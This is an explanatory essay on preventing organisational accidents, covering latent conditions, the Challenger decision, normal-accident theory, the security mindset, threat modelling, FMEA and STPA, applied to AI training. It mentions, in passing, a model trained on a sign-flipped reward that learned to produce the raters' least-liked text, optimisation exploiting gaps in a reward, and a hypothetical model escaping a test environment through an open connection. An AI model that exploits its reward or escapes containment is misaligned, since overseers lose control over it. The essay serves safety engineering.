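# Preventing organisational accidents: safety culture, security mindset, pre-mortems and the evidence that they work

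## What an organisational accident is, and why good intentions do not prevent one

An organisational accident is a serious accident that no one intended and whose causes lie in how an organisation works. The psychologist James Reason gave the idea its best-known form in a series of papers and then in a 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. Most of the classic cases date from the 1980s: the gas leak at Bhopal, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the reactor explosion at Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry off Zeebrugge. The organisations involved had engineers, rules and safety equipment, and nobody in them wanted a disaster. Researchers have been trying since then to explain why these precautions and good intentions did not prevent the accidents.

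An early case from AI development did no damage outside the laboratory, and its causes are unusually easy to see. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and seven colleagues at OpenAI were training GPT-2, a language model, by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding the model for outputs that a separate system scores highly. The team trained this scoring system on the choices of paid raters, who compared samples of text. One task was to continue passages from books in a positive tone.

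OpenAI's announcement, *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), and the full paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), both describe how a routine tidying of the code introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward, so that the model was rewarded most for the text that raters liked least. A flipped reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty for drifting away from natural language, so the model still wrote fluently. Because the team had told raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when it had finished. They later suggested that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers halt an assembly line, would have allowed any rater to stop the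 training.

This result required three ordinary things in combination. Programmers tidy code all the time, the rule about explicit text was sensible, and long training runs go on overnight.

Other AI disasters would have different causes. In misuse, a person deliberately uses an AI system to do harm. In misalignment, the system itself pursues ends that its makers did not want. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) separates organisational risks from both of these, and from the risks of a race between competing developers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) instead treats accidents as an amplifier that makes every other risk more likely and more severe, and does not give them their own category.

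Grey and Segerie have a point, because the line quickly becomes hard to draw. GPT-2 behaved badly because its training rewarded bad behaviour, which happened because of a faulty edit in a run that nobody was watching. A more capable model might get out of a test environment because an engineer left a network connection open. Thieves might copy a model because its owner had skimped on security. Each of these events has an organisational cause and another cause. The term "organisational accident" is still useful for them because it identifies what the organisation could have changed beforehand.

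### Layers of defence and latent conditions

In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, Reason (1990) observed that engineers had made many hazardous technologies largely proof against any single human or component failure. A disaster therefore required several failures together, each necessary but none sufficient. Reason divided the human failures into two groups. Active failures are errors and violations by people at the controls, such as pilots, train drivers and control-room staff, that do immediate harm. Latent failures are earlier decisions, mostly by designers, managers, regulators and maintenance staff, whose effects stay dormant until a local event triggers them.

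The ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge harbour with its bow doors open, which was an active failure by the crew. But the crew was overworked and too small, management was pressing hard to keep the schedule at Dover, and an unusually high tide and an unsuitable dock made the ship sit nose-down. James Reason compared the older weaknesses to pathogens that a body carries for years before it falls ill.

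He later changed the term to latent conditions. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of Reason's models, reports that he did so on the advice of John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, because a decision can create a weakness in a system without being an error. A latent condition is a weakness created by earlier decisions that does no harm until it combines with other failures.

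Reason took evidence from the American nuclear industry. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations had analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. It attributed 52% of them to human performance, 33% to design and 7% to manufacturing, so people were responsible for at least 92%. Reason calculated that operators had started only about 8%, and that most of the rest came from maintenance or from decisions higher up. The 8% should be treated with caution because it roughly matches a count of only failures to follow procedures, which made up 16% of the human-performance group. Including gaps in knowledge or poor communication would raise it. Still, 43% of that group came from faulty procedures and documents, which operators seldom write.

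Reason argues that well-meaning managers let latent conditions build up mainly because they get poor feedback on safety. Spending on production brings fairly certain results, and the feedback is quick and pleasant. When spending on safety works, there is nothing to see, and chance plays such a large part in accidents that one may happen in a careful year and none in a careless one. Production and safety are compatible in the long run, but short-term budgets often have to favour one of them, and managers have better evidence for the benefits of spending on production. They can also blame a bad safety record on careless operators and point to all the safety devices they have installed. These devices add to the problem, because the more automatic protection a plant has, the less its operators can see of its true state.

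The familiar picture of an organisational accident dates from 1987. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Wreathall drew a row of overlapping planes on a paper napkin in a pub, and Reason put holes in them. Each plane is a layer of an organisation or one of its defences, each hole is a weakness, and an accident happens when the holes line up. The Australian air-safety investigator Rob Lee later compared the planes to slices of Swiss cheese. The picture became famous through *Human error* (Reason, 2000), an article for doctors that contrasted blaming individuals for forgetfulness or inattention with looking at the system in which they work.

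Some arithmetic shows both the attraction of layers and the catch. Suppose that a developer has four of them, say a code review, an automated test, a monitoring program and an engineer on call, and that each misses one failure in ten. If the layers fail independently of one another, the chance that a fault slips past all four is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

Now suppose that in 1% of cases a single cause disables all four together. A looming deadline might do it: reviewers skim, someone skips the test, the monitoring program is not ready and the engineer on call is busy elsewhere. In those cases everything gets through, and the total becomes

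0.01 + (0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0101, or about 1 in 100.

The shared cause makes an accident a hundred times more likely and accounts for nearly all of the risk. Adding a fifth layer that the same deadline would also disable leaves the risk at about 1 in 100, as does halving the miss rate of every layer. But cutting the probability of the shared cause from 1% to 0.1% lowers the risk to about 1 in 900.

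The engineer Nancy Leveson, a critic of the cheese model whom Larouzee and Le Coze quote, objects that it assumes the barriers are independent and the holes line up partly by chance. If one budget cut makes holes in every slice, they do not line up by chance. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that critics have focused on the simplified drawing of 2000 and overlooked earlier versions. A 1993 version has a separate arrow from management decisions straight to the defences, which Reason added after studying accident reports, including Challenger's. This answers the charge against Reason, but people who have seen only the slices may still multiply small probabilities together as if the barriers were independent. Reason conceded that no experiment could refute the model and said he had never meant it as a testable scientific theory. It is best used as a reminder to look for earlier causes within the organisation.

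In 1990, Reason had already raised a difficulty with looking upstream. He wrote that the pathogen comparison would be worthless if investigators could find latent failures only after a particular accident.

### The Challenger launch decision

NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on 28 January 1986 after nine years of warnings about the part that failed. Two solid rocket boosters helped lift the shuttle towards orbit. The contractor Morton Thiokol built them under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Each booster was a stack of steel cases, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside, the second as a backup to the first.

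The Presidential Commission that investigated the accident traced the trouble back to a 1977 test in which engineers filled a case with water under pressure. They expected the joint to squeeze tighter, but it bent open. Thiokol did not think this mattered much, but Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, did. He called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" and drafted two memos on the subject, which his branch chief signed and sent up in January 1978 and January 1979. The Commission found no reply to either. In 1980 NASA formally listed the joint as having a backup seal, but noted in the same entry that nobody knew whether the second ring would work once the pressure passed 40% of its maximum. Two years later, Marshall's managers accepted that it would not and changed the classification, but they continued the flights.

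After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that hot gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The designers had expected no gas to touch the rings. Yet nobody mentioned the erosion at the top-level review before the next flight, and as more flights came back with damaged rings, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2015), in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, asked how competent people could do this. Her answer was the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed it yet. When something unexpected happens, engineers look into it, find what seems to be the cause and make a repair. The next flight goes well, which appears to confirm the repair. When the damage comes back, a little worse, they compare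 it with the damage they have already accepted and forget the original standard of no damage. Vaughan says in Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* that the engineers and managers "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk". Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, found that managers were far more optimistic than engineers about the odds of losing a shuttle. *Reflections on safety*, an essay by a former spacecraft engineer, quotes his objection that erosion was a warning, and that having survived it before was no guarantee for the next time.

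In June 1985 engineers found that gas had got past a primary seal and eroded the backup behind it, this time in a nozzle joint. In July NASA imposed a launch constraint, which formally barred flights until someone resolved the problem. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, waived it for six flights in a row. According to the Presidential Commission, the two most senior managers in the launch decision, Jesse Moore and Arnold Aldrich, did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

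On 27 January 1986 high winds delayed the launch by a day, and forecasters expected the temperature to fall to the low twenties Fahrenheit overnight. At 2 p.m. the mission management team discussed how the cold might affect drains, emergency showers and fire-suppression water, but no one mentioned O-rings. Half an hour later, at Thiokol's plant in Utah, Robert Ebeling met with engineers who were alarmed because nobody had tested or flown the boosters in anything close to that cold. At 5.45 p.m. Thiokol telephoned Marshall with its concerns. Judson Lovingood, the deputy shuttle project manager there, understood the call as a recommendation to delay and thought Aldrich should be told. His superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed looking into, and decided not to take the matter higher.

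A second call began at about 8.45 p.m., with Thiokol's charts now in front of everyone. The engineers advised against launching below 53°F, and the forecast for launch time was about 26°F. But Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that they had used the same data to support earlier launches, and that gas had also leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F, which made the link with cold look doubtful. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission that NASA did not accept the 53-degree limit and asked for a reassessment. The Utah team left the line to confer privately, and senior managers reversed the recommendation, one of them after being advised to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's engineers still objected. Moore and Aldrich never heard about the original advice or the objections.

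Challenger lifted off the next morning and broke apart about 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard. The Presidential Commission found that the seals in a joint of the right-hand booster had failed.

The Presidential Commission blamed poor communication above all. It judged that the people at the top would very probably not have launched had they known the facts. Others explained the decision by groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress dissent. Astronomy reports Vaughan's view that the managers and engineers had followed every prescribed procedure and believed they were doing everything possible. If she is right, better communication would have led the people at the top to hear that the risk was acceptable, because most of those closest to the joint believed it was.

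The Commission's evidence supports both readings. Vaughan's account fits the silence at the readiness reviews well, because neither Thiokol's management nor Marshall's project managers regarded the erosion as critical, so they had nothing to report. But Reinartz plainly failed to pass on a doubt when he decided not to call Aldrich, and Marshall never entered the 1981 erosion in the system it used to track other flight anomalies. That is hard to reconcile with every procedure having been followed. If the problem was communication, preventing another accident requires better ways of raising doubts. If Vaughan is right, it also requires a fixed standard, set before the first anomaly, against which to measure the latest one.

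### Are accidents normal?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow gave a general answer to whether better management could have prevented an accident like NASA's or only postponed it. The book grew out of his study of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) sets out his argument and the replies to it.

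Perrow classified systems by two properties. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see or understand. It is tightly coupled when a change in one part quickly alters many others, leaving no slack for recovery. At Three Mile Island, as Hendrycks and colleagues recount, a maintenance tag covered a valve's indicator lights, and the operators did not notice that the valve was closed. Such a slip is a nuisance in a simple system, but Perrow argued that where complexity and tight coupling combine, small failures will sooner or later interact in a way that no one foresaw and spread faster than anyone can work out what is happening. He called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's design.

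Perrow argued that adding backups and safety devices, the usual engineering remedy, makes matters worse because each one is another part that can interact with the others. His best example is the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. He concluded that people should not build systems of this type if an accident would be catastrophic.

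Researchers around Todd La Porte at Berkeley, notably Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, responded by studying organisations that seemed to do what Perrow thought impossible. Roberts proposed calling an organisation a high-reliability organisation if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. The group's main examples were American air traffic control, a Californian electricity utility and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers.

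These organisations changed how they worked as the danger changed, which Reason thought was perhaps the most significant finding of all. In quiet periods, people followed rank and written procedure. When the pace rose, authority passed to whoever had the relevant skill, whatever their rank. If a controller's screen filled with aircraft, colleagues gathered round silently, pointed to any dangers they saw, and left when the load eased. In emergencies, everyone carried out duties they had rehearsed. La Porte stressed agreement that safety and performance both mattered, and constant learning from small failures. Weick stressed a shared culture that lets an organisation trust local staff to act independently but consistently with one another.

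If Perrow is right, the long-run record of a complex and tightly coupled technology depends mostly on its design. Good management may reduce everyday failures, but a catastrophe will eventually happen, and extra safety devices may make it happen sooner. If the high-reliability researchers are right, two organisations that run the same technology can have very different records, and the better one can keep its record clean for as long as it maintains its habits. Both theories are hard to test against accident records, because a follower of Perrow can say that any safe plant has not run for long enough, and a follower of La Porte can say that any organisation that has a disaster was never highly reliable.

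Dulac and colleagues think that both camps are partly wrong, but their objections to the high-reliability school are more damaging. They argue that almost any organisation would pass Roberts's test, because one can imagine a catastrophe in every second of a hazardous operation. The school's examples also fail to meet Perrow's conditions. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting the handovers between them and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can call off flying in bad weather. La Porte also described organisations that knew almost everything technical about what they were doing, and the space shuttle programme was far from that. At any time the shuttle was flying with more than 3,000 waivers, and it had just over 4,000 components whose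 failure could destroy it, either alone or if a backup also failed.

Dulac and colleagues object that Perrow considered only one way of making a system safer, which is redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, replace a dangerous material, simplify a design or add slack. They can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink. Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, then become things to reduce. This seems the most useful of the three positions, though Dulac and colleagues admit that reducing them can also reduce performance, which is usually why people build complex and tightly coupled systems.

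### How the ideas reached AI safety

Hendrycks and colleagues brought most of this literature together for AI developers in 2023. Their chapter on organisational risks opens with Challenger, then covers Chernobyl, Three Mile Island and an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in 1979 that killed at least 66 people. They chose these cases to show that catastrophes happen even without malice or strong competition. The cases do show this for malice, but Challenger is a less clear example for competition than they suggest. Although no rival was competing with NASA to launch, Dulac and colleagues describe an agency under steady pressure to fly more missions to justify its budget.

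The 2019 sign error is their example of an accident in AI development itself. They write that the model produced "hate-filled and sexually explicit text", whereas OpenAI's account mentions only the explicit kind, but this difference does not affect their argument. They contend that AI is a worse case than rockets or reactors, because engineers understand those from well-established theory and build them from tested parts, while AI developers cannot fully explain how their models work. Models are also very easy to copy, so a leak may be impossible to undo. They accept Perrow's view that accidents will happen, and conclude that developers should concentrate on keeping small accidents from growing into catastrophes. They share the high-reliability researchers' hope that an organisation with a strong safety culture can manage this. They also adopt Reason's layers of defence, which for an AI developer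 might include safety culture, tests by hired adversaries, detection of unusual behaviour, information security and openness about how systems work.

The borrowed ideas do not fit together easily. La Porte's organisations had nearly complete technical knowledge, and Hendrycks and colleagues insist that AI developers are far from having it. They acknowledge that high-reliability practices are "not a panacea" and that AI will need more. The layers could again fail from a shared cause, because one company, working to one release date, may be running all of them. Some of the design principles that Hendrycks and colleagues list directly address this, especially separation of duties and loose coupling, which stop one person's decision or one malfunction from affecting everything at once.

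Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) take the criticism further in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They regard the Swiss cheese model as an older way of thinking that assumes failures are random. They argue that disasters such as Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl happened because people failed, for social, political and economic reasons, to act on hazards they already knew about, rather than by coincidence. They think AI developers are repeating this pattern when they look for safety in a model's test scores and neglect the incentives and time pressure in the organisation around it.

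Ray's memos of 1978 and 1979 fit that description exactly. It is hard to draw general rules from such cases, though, because Kroll and colleagues chose accidents that had already happened, and investigators search the files after an accident for signs of what led to it. The files of any large engineering project contain many memos raising concerns, most of which are never followed by a disaster, and an engineer reading them in advance does not know which ones will be.

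## Searching for ways to fail: security mindset, threat models and hazard analysis

Leon Ray, an engineer, wrote his memos because he happened to distrust one joint. An organisation that wants to find its latent conditions before an accident needs a more dependable method. Engineers have developed several, ranging from the security mindset, a habit of thought from computer security, to formal hazard analyses set out in pages of tables.

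### The security mindset

In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend. The box contained a card to send to the manufacturer, which would then post ants to the address written on it. His friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail, but Schneier was interested that the company would send them to any address. He wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. He blamed the poor security of voting machines and medical devices on designers who were too busy making them work to consider how they could fail. He suspected that this habit is harder to teach than technical knowledge, but he praised a University of Washington course in which students wrote security reviews of everyday things such as pill boxes and traffic lights.

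Several commenters on Schneier's essay objected that good engineers think about failure constantly. Another replied that engineers mostly think about unintelligent failures, such as floods and lightning, which do not target a building's weakest point. But he added that these are often far more likely than malice, so in practice the engineer may be the better person to listen to. If so, the security mindset would seem to offer little help in preventing accidents.

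Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, divides the security mindset into two skills in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional conversation published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The easier skill, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder skill is guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions.

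His main example is a computer that checks passwords. An ordinarily paranoid programmer puts the password list in a protected place, encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. The computer can still recover the passwords, so an unforeseen fault might make it do so. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled version that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The computer scrambles whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. The safety of the passwords then no longer depends on nobody being able to read the file.

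Hiding seven keys in seven places would add little, because a fault that exposes the first two will probably expose the others. The four layers of defence in the earlier arithmetic failed from the same kind of shared cause. Yudkowsky would still protect the file in case the hash is breakable, but he wants one main defence that ought to hold by itself. He suggests writing down the story of why a system is safe, listing every factual assumption in it, and asking whether one actually believes each. He says this probably won't work, because people tend to leave out the important assumptions.

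None of this requires an attacker. In MIRI's dialogue, a program accepts inputs of one kilobyte, of which there are about 10²⁴⁰⁰, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. The chance that a random input is a bad one is

10¹⁰⁰ ÷ 10²⁴⁰⁰ = 1 in 10²³⁰⁰.

Testing the program on a billion random inputs a second would not turn up a bad one before the end of the universe. A search that favours bad inputs may find one quickly, whether or not a person conducts it. Reinforcement learning is this kind of search, aimed at high-scoring outputs. If the scoring differs somewhere from what the developers want, training is likely to find the difference, even if random text might never reveal it. In 2019, one night of training was enough for an OpenAI model to learn to produce the text its raters liked least.

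Large systems also reach rare states through volume alone. A combination of circumstances that occurs once in a million requests will occur a thousand times a day in a service that handles a billion requests daily. A shared cause, such as a deadline, can also make failures coincide without anyone planning it.

The mindset also changes what counts as a serious warning. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, treat any bug that might crash it as a critical security hole, even if nobody can show how an intruder would use it. A crash proves that some of the code does not work as the developers thought. By OpenBSD's standard, the O-ring erosion of 1981 was serious however shallow it was, because it showed that the joint did not work as the shuttle's designers thought.

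### Where worst-case thinking stops

A literal search for every false assumption would never end. One of Schneier's readers warned that constantly looking for every possible threat would make life paranoid and crippling. The computer scientist James Mickens, whom Schneier quotes in *Mickens on Security*, compared the threat models in security papers to the plots of telenovelas. He joked that, for most purposes, an adversary is either Mossad or not Mossad, and that a good password and some care with email will probably be enough if it's not Mossad.

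The security professional in MIRI's dialogue answers a similar complaint by saying that nobody can negotiate with Murphy's law, and that people without the mindset always fail to secure a complex system. This is a fictional character's assertion, unsupported by any count of successes and failures. The password example offers a better reply, which is that worst-case thinking about assumptions can shorten the list of worries. Once the system no longer depends on the file staying secret, the programmer doesn't need to imagine every way someone might read it.

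Yudkowsky reasons in the same way about an AI system that might improve suddenly while its developers sleep. He would have the system measure its own improvement and suspend itself at a set limit until a programmer has checked the progress. If the measurement works, the developers are safe however fast the system improves, so he would not try to guess the speed.

A team cannot remove every assumption, and it must decide how many to examine. The sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, makes this depend on how new the system is. The developers of a simple internet device may manage with standard protections and software that others have already checked. Developers who build something so new that they must invent their own best practices face a much more serious task. The size of the possible loss should matter as well. A team can reasonably stop when the remaining scenarios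 lead only to losses it is prepared to bear, but it must write down those losses.

### Threat modelling

A threat model is a written account of what must be protected, what could harm it, and how. Methods differ in detail, but a typical one has five steps, shown here for a team that trains a language model.

1. List the assets, meaning anything whose loss or failure would matter. The team might list the model, the code that computes the reward, the records of each run, and the ability to stop a run.
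2. Draw the system. The diagram shows people, programs and stores of data, what passes between them, and where a trusted part accepts something from a less trusted one.
3. List threats by category, so that the result depends less on what people happen to remember. The STRIDE scheme has six categories: false identity, tampering, denying one's actions, leaks, loss of service, and gaining powers that nobody granted. Under tampering, the team might write that someone changes the reward code without review. At this stage it does not matter whether that person is a thief or a colleague tidying up.
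4. Rank the threats by how much harm they would do and how likely they are.
5. Give each important threat a fix, a person responsible and a date, and repeat the exercise when the system changes.

Security specialists have recommended threat modelling for more than 30 years, but hardly anyone had measured its effects inside a working organisation before *The Battle for New York* (Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, 2018). This field study took place at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the computer systems of 143 city departments, agencies and offices with more than 300,000 employees. The Command had not used threat modelling before the study and relied mainly on suppliers' products that met city and industry guidelines.

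Between June and November 2017, 25 of the Command's 67 staff completed the study. Each took a one-hour class and had a one-hour individual session to apply Center of Gravity, a method from military planning, to their own job. Participants write down an objective, list the assets that support it, and pick the one that all the others depend on. They then work out what this asset has to do, what it needs to do it, and what could cut off each of those needs. Finally, they list who or what could exploit each weakness, from foreign states to badly trained colleagues, and write a defence plan. On average this took less than 37 minutes.

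The participants proposed 147 measures. They judged that 33% were new, 31% improved on existing defences, and 36% were already adequately in place. Two of the Command's leaders thought that 24 of the 25 plans would counter the threats they addressed, but that only 16 were detailed enough for staff to act on immediately. Thirty days later, 21 participants said they had carried out at least one measure, and 20 said they regularly used ideas from the method. Four of the other five had been too busy with urgent work.

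Records from the first 120 days give firmer evidence. Staff put 1,331 new sensors on computers that nobody had been monitoring. The sensors detected 541 intrusion attempts, and analysts rated 59 of them critical. An extra login check on 80 accounts stopped attempts to take over five accounts with special privileges. In a 24-hour trial, outside researchers found three previously unknown flaws in a public web server, and the Command repaired them.

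The exercise also found hazards that didn't involve an enemy. Seven participants worried about physical access to network equipment, and all of them thought accidental damage was the most likely threat. Six said that a typing mistake in a configuration file could cause trouble, and the Command began to require a second person for every change to its access lists. It also started testing its backup servers.

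Stevens and colleagues had no comparison group, so they could not tell how much the staff would have achieved by spending the same two hours thinking about security in some other way. The participants were volunteers, and the leaders who graded the plans worked for the Command, although they did spot and reject a fake entry that the researchers had slipped in. The figure of 541 should also be read with caution, because new sensors on unmonitored machines would have detected intrusion attempts however staff had decided where to put them.

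Many of the measures were standard advice. The researchers regard this as a finding in itself, because the Command had complied with federal, state and local rules without adopting those measures. The study is good evidence that a short, structured exercise can get an organisation to adopt sensible measures it has neglected. It is much weaker evidence that threat modelling uncovers dangers nobody in the field has thought of, and 120 days is too short to show an effect on rare disasters.

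### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, goes through a process or machine one part at a time and asks how each could fail. The aerospace and car industries used it widely before hospitals took it up in the 1990s. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose a process, usually one with high risk.
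2. Assemble a team from the different professions involved.
3. Draw the process as a flowchart and list the ways each step could fail, with causes and effects.
4. Score each failure.
5. Recommend actions to remove or reduce the risk, and decide how to measure the results.

For AI systems, *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* gives questions for the third step, such as what a component must not do, what has gone wrong with it before, and what could go wrong where it connects to other components.

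The score is called the risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × probability × detectability.

The team usually rates each factor from 1 to 10. A 10 for detectability means people will probably not notice the failure in time. The product therefore ranges from 1 to 1,000, and the team deals with the failures that score highest first.

This calculation treats ranks as if they were quantities. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has established that it is twice as bad, so multiplying it by another rank gives a number with no clear meaning. Quality Digest (2020) compares two manufacturing faults:

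Fault A: severity 10 × probability 8 × detectability 3 = 240

Fault B: severity 3 × probability 8 × detectability 10 = 240

Inspectors will catch most cases of fault A, but any they miss can kill a customer. Fault B will usually reach customers but only slightly annoy them, yet it gets the same priority as fault A.

Shebl and colleagues describe further problems, drawing on earlier work by Bowles. Failures scored 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both come to 192, but adding one point to severity, the first score, raises the first total to 256 and the second only to 216. The scale also has large gaps, because only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and the next highest after 1,000 is 900. Some numbers, such as 60 and 120, can each come from 24 different combinations of scores.

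The car industry has since dropped the number. In 2019 the Automotive Industry Action Group and its German counterpart published a joint handbook that replaced it with tables of action priorities (AIAG, 2019). These give the most weight to severity, then to probability, then to detection. The previous rules already required attention to any severity of 9 or 10, whatever the overall number. The tables remove the multiplication, but teams still rely on their own judgement to rate each factor.

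Shebl and colleagues tested that judgement at two teaching hospitals in the same English health trust. In 2009 a team at each hospital had analysed how staff prescribed, gave and monitored the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. A researcher then followed pharmacists on their ward visits for two weeks and found that the teams had described the main steps correctly. The trust's database held 22 relevant incidents from three years, and 13 were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most common kind of incident in the database, which neither team had listed.

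The teams also rated the severity of most failures between 5 and 7, while the matching incidents had caused little or no harm. This gap is partly expected, because an FMEA rates the harm a failure could cause and an incident report usually records the harm it did cause. Twenty-two incidents is also a small sample, and hospital staff do not report everything. Even so, two teams of specialists should not have overlooked missed doses.

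The teams did not agree with each other either. Each listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 were on both lists, and their scores differed so much that they would have set different priorities. A method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. If they searched independently and every failure was equally easy to find, the total would be about

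50 × 50 ÷ 17 ≈ 147.

Together the teams found 83 failures, which would leave 64 that neither noticed. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious failures, which inflates the overlap.

Published analyses of radiosurgery, which treats tumours with precisely aimed radiation, vary even more, listing from 86 to 409 ways to fail, according to *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*. The studies may differ in equipment and in how much of the process they cover, so this range is weaker evidence of disagreement than the hospital comparison. Still, one team's list clearly includes only some of the possible failures. An organisation can improve the list by having a second team make its own separately, checking the result against incident records, and adding a less formal exercise such as a pre-mortem, in which the team imagines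 that its plan has already failed.

Kroll and colleagues warn that risk management can become an end in itself, with people following procedures whether or not risk falls. They also criticise analysts who accept a manufacturer's word that a part rarely fails and then ignore the risk. Even good evidence about a part can mislead, as their example from Boeing shows. The company told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was safe because it had performed well in a military tanker. The 737 MAX version differed in important ways that nobody explained to pilots, and a series of fatal crashes followed.

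### Accidents in which nothing breaks

FMEA looks for parts that fail, but some accidents happen even though every part does what its designers intended. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its software was designed to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. These sensors normally produced false signals when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention this. The software treated the signals as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the surface.

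A Lufthansa Airbus had a similar problem at Warsaw in 1993. To keep pilots from using reverse thrust in the air, the software checked for signs that the plane had landed, including a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut. The plane touched down on one side first in a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. According to slides by John Thomas (2018), an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reverse thrust was unavailable for nine seconds, by which time the plane was 1,525 metres down a 2,800-metre runway. Two people died. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later lowered the threshold to 2 tons.

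Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, to find this kind of problem in advance. It treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which may be a person, a team or a program, gives commands to some process and receives feedback about what the process is doing. An accident can follow when a command is wrong for the circumstances, even if the controller and the process both work normally. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages:

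1. List the losses that the organisation will not accept and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions in its surroundings.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives which commands, and what feedback comes back.
3. Ask of each command whether it could be unsafe in any of four ways: nobody gives it, someone gives it when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon.
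4. Work out loss scenarios, meaning the reasons why each unsafe command might occur and how it could lead to harm.

The last stage relies most on the analyst's imagination, and newcomers may get stuck there. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a more formal procedure, partly so that reviewers can see which scenarios are missing.

Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many others, at a much lower cost. But they advocate the method, and for details of the comparisons they mainly refer readers to presentations at their own workshops. Mylius reports more specific evidence from a pilot at Google, on which two engineers worked part-time for five months. According to the resulting account, the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if Google had done it at the start. That is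 easier to judge in hindsight, but the cost was small for a company of Google's size.

### A worked example: starting and stopping a training run

Suppose a developer applies STPA to a long AI training run like the one that went wrong in 2019. The losses to avoid are harm to people outside the company and the waste of a usable model. One hazard is that training continues while the reward, the data or the restrictions on the model differ from what the team approved. Inverting this hazard gives a safety constraint, which is that training must not continue in that state. A second constraint is that if training does continue, someone or something must detect the problem and stop the run before harm results.

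A simple control structure has a research lead who approves the run, an engineer on call who starts and stops it, and a program that updates the model. Feedback consists of charts of the reward, samples of the model's text and remarks from raters. The table applies the third stage to three commands.

| Command | Not given | Given when harmful | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
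| Start the run | Causes delay but no hazard | The engineer starts a run with reward code that nobody has checked | The run starts before the monitoring program is ready | Does not apply |
| Approve continuing | A healthy run pauses, with no hazard | The lead approves although the samples look wrong | The lead approves before the latest samples arrive | Monday's approval still covers the run after Wednesday's code change |
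| Stop the run | Training goes on rewarding the wrong text | The engineer shuts down the whole cluster and loses the records that would explain the fault | The order comes after the harm | An automatic restart resumes training before anyone has found the cause |

The fourth stage is to work out how each of these could come about. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), a chapter on applying Leveson's ideas to AI, lists four things a controller needs: a goal, the power to act, a way to observe the process, and a correct model of how the process behaves. A problem with any of these could make a stop order come too late. The engineer's goal may be to keep expensive computers busy, with no rule about when to stop. The raters may see the problem but have no power to act. The samples may sit unread until morning. The engineer may also believe that a rising reward means better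 text, which is false if the reward has the wrong sign.

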